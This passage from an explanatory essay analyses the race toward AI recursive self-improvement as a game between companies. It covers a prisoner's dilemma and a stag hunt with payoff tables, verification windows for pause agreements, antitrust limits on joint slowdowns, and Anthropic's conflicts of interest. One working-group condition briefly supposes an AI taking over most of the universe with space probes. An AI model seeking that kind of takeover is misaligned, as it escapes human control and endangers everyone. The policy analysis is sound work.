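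Suppose first that the damage from two projects adds up. Starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r* whatever the other player does, so each player starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is below one half, both are better off than if neither had started. When *r* is between one half and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.75, for example, both players start and each loses 0.5, when both could have had 0 by not starting. When *r* is above 1, neither player has a reason to start, even if the other does.

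The result changes if a second project adds no further risk. This could happen if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. When *r* is 1.5, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player starts | Second player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First player starts | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| First player holds back | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

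Each player does best by holding back if the other does too, but if one starts, the other may as well start, because the risk is already there and it can at least have the benefits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living alone, but if one is going to light them anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks companies might end up in the bad outcome out of habit, because they have always pressed ahead with less dangerous systems.

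In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating even if it is sure the other will comply, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, confidence that the other will comply may be enough. If a player thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, it does better to hold back when *q* is greater than 1/*r*. It needs to be more than two-thirds sure at an *r* of 1.5 but only more than 10% sure at an *r* of 10, so companies need less trust in each other when they believe the technology is more dangerous.

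Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two versions. If a second project added half as much damage as the first, the game at an *r* of 1.5 would still be a stag hunt. In that case, insisting on verified restraint is a sensible way for Anthropic to reach the better outcome. It is a weaker reason to go ahead when others might be willing to stop, because rivals can see Anthropic's choice and may be waiting for the same assurance.

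The model greatly simplifies the situation by assuming that all players are equally careful, suffer equally and each make a single clear decision, whereas companies automate research gradually. Conitzer suggests that defining a red line could make the decision clearer, which is one use for a capability threshold.

At an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others proposed conditions ranging from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because people imagined different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, some an AI that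 ran its own factories, and others an AI whose ideas people couldn't understand at all. Better cybersecurity would help a good deal with the first but very little with the last.

### The case against slowing down

Anthropic objects to stopping alone mainly because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The objection is strongest if the careful company is much safer than its rivals and would use its position to reduce the risk from everyone's systems. But every company can believe this about itself, and no company will stop if they all act on that belief.

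An agreement between companies or countries avoids this problem but needs verification. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two countries, each tempted to make a secret advance that pays off later. In the model, monitoring has to detect cheating within a window equal to the time the lagging country would need to catch up, minus the delay in carrying out a response. If that window were three months, an inspection every six months could come too late. Verified safety research lengthens the time available in the model. Faster progress through better software would be hard to see from outside, and closer inspection could expose the algorithms to a rival.

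Agreements between companies to slow down may also be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could count even if its purpose was safety. A government limit would avoid much of this problem, which is one reason the staff statement's appeal to Washington is more practical than a private agreement.

Sceptics suspect that companies warn about self-improvement to advertise how powerful their products are. Conitzer doubts that a company would market a product by stressing how much damage it could do. A better reason for suspicion is how much the companies stand to gain from going ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share-offering documents as Anthropic telling investors that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading,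 the people who decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold also run a company that has told investors it needs to go beyond that threshold.
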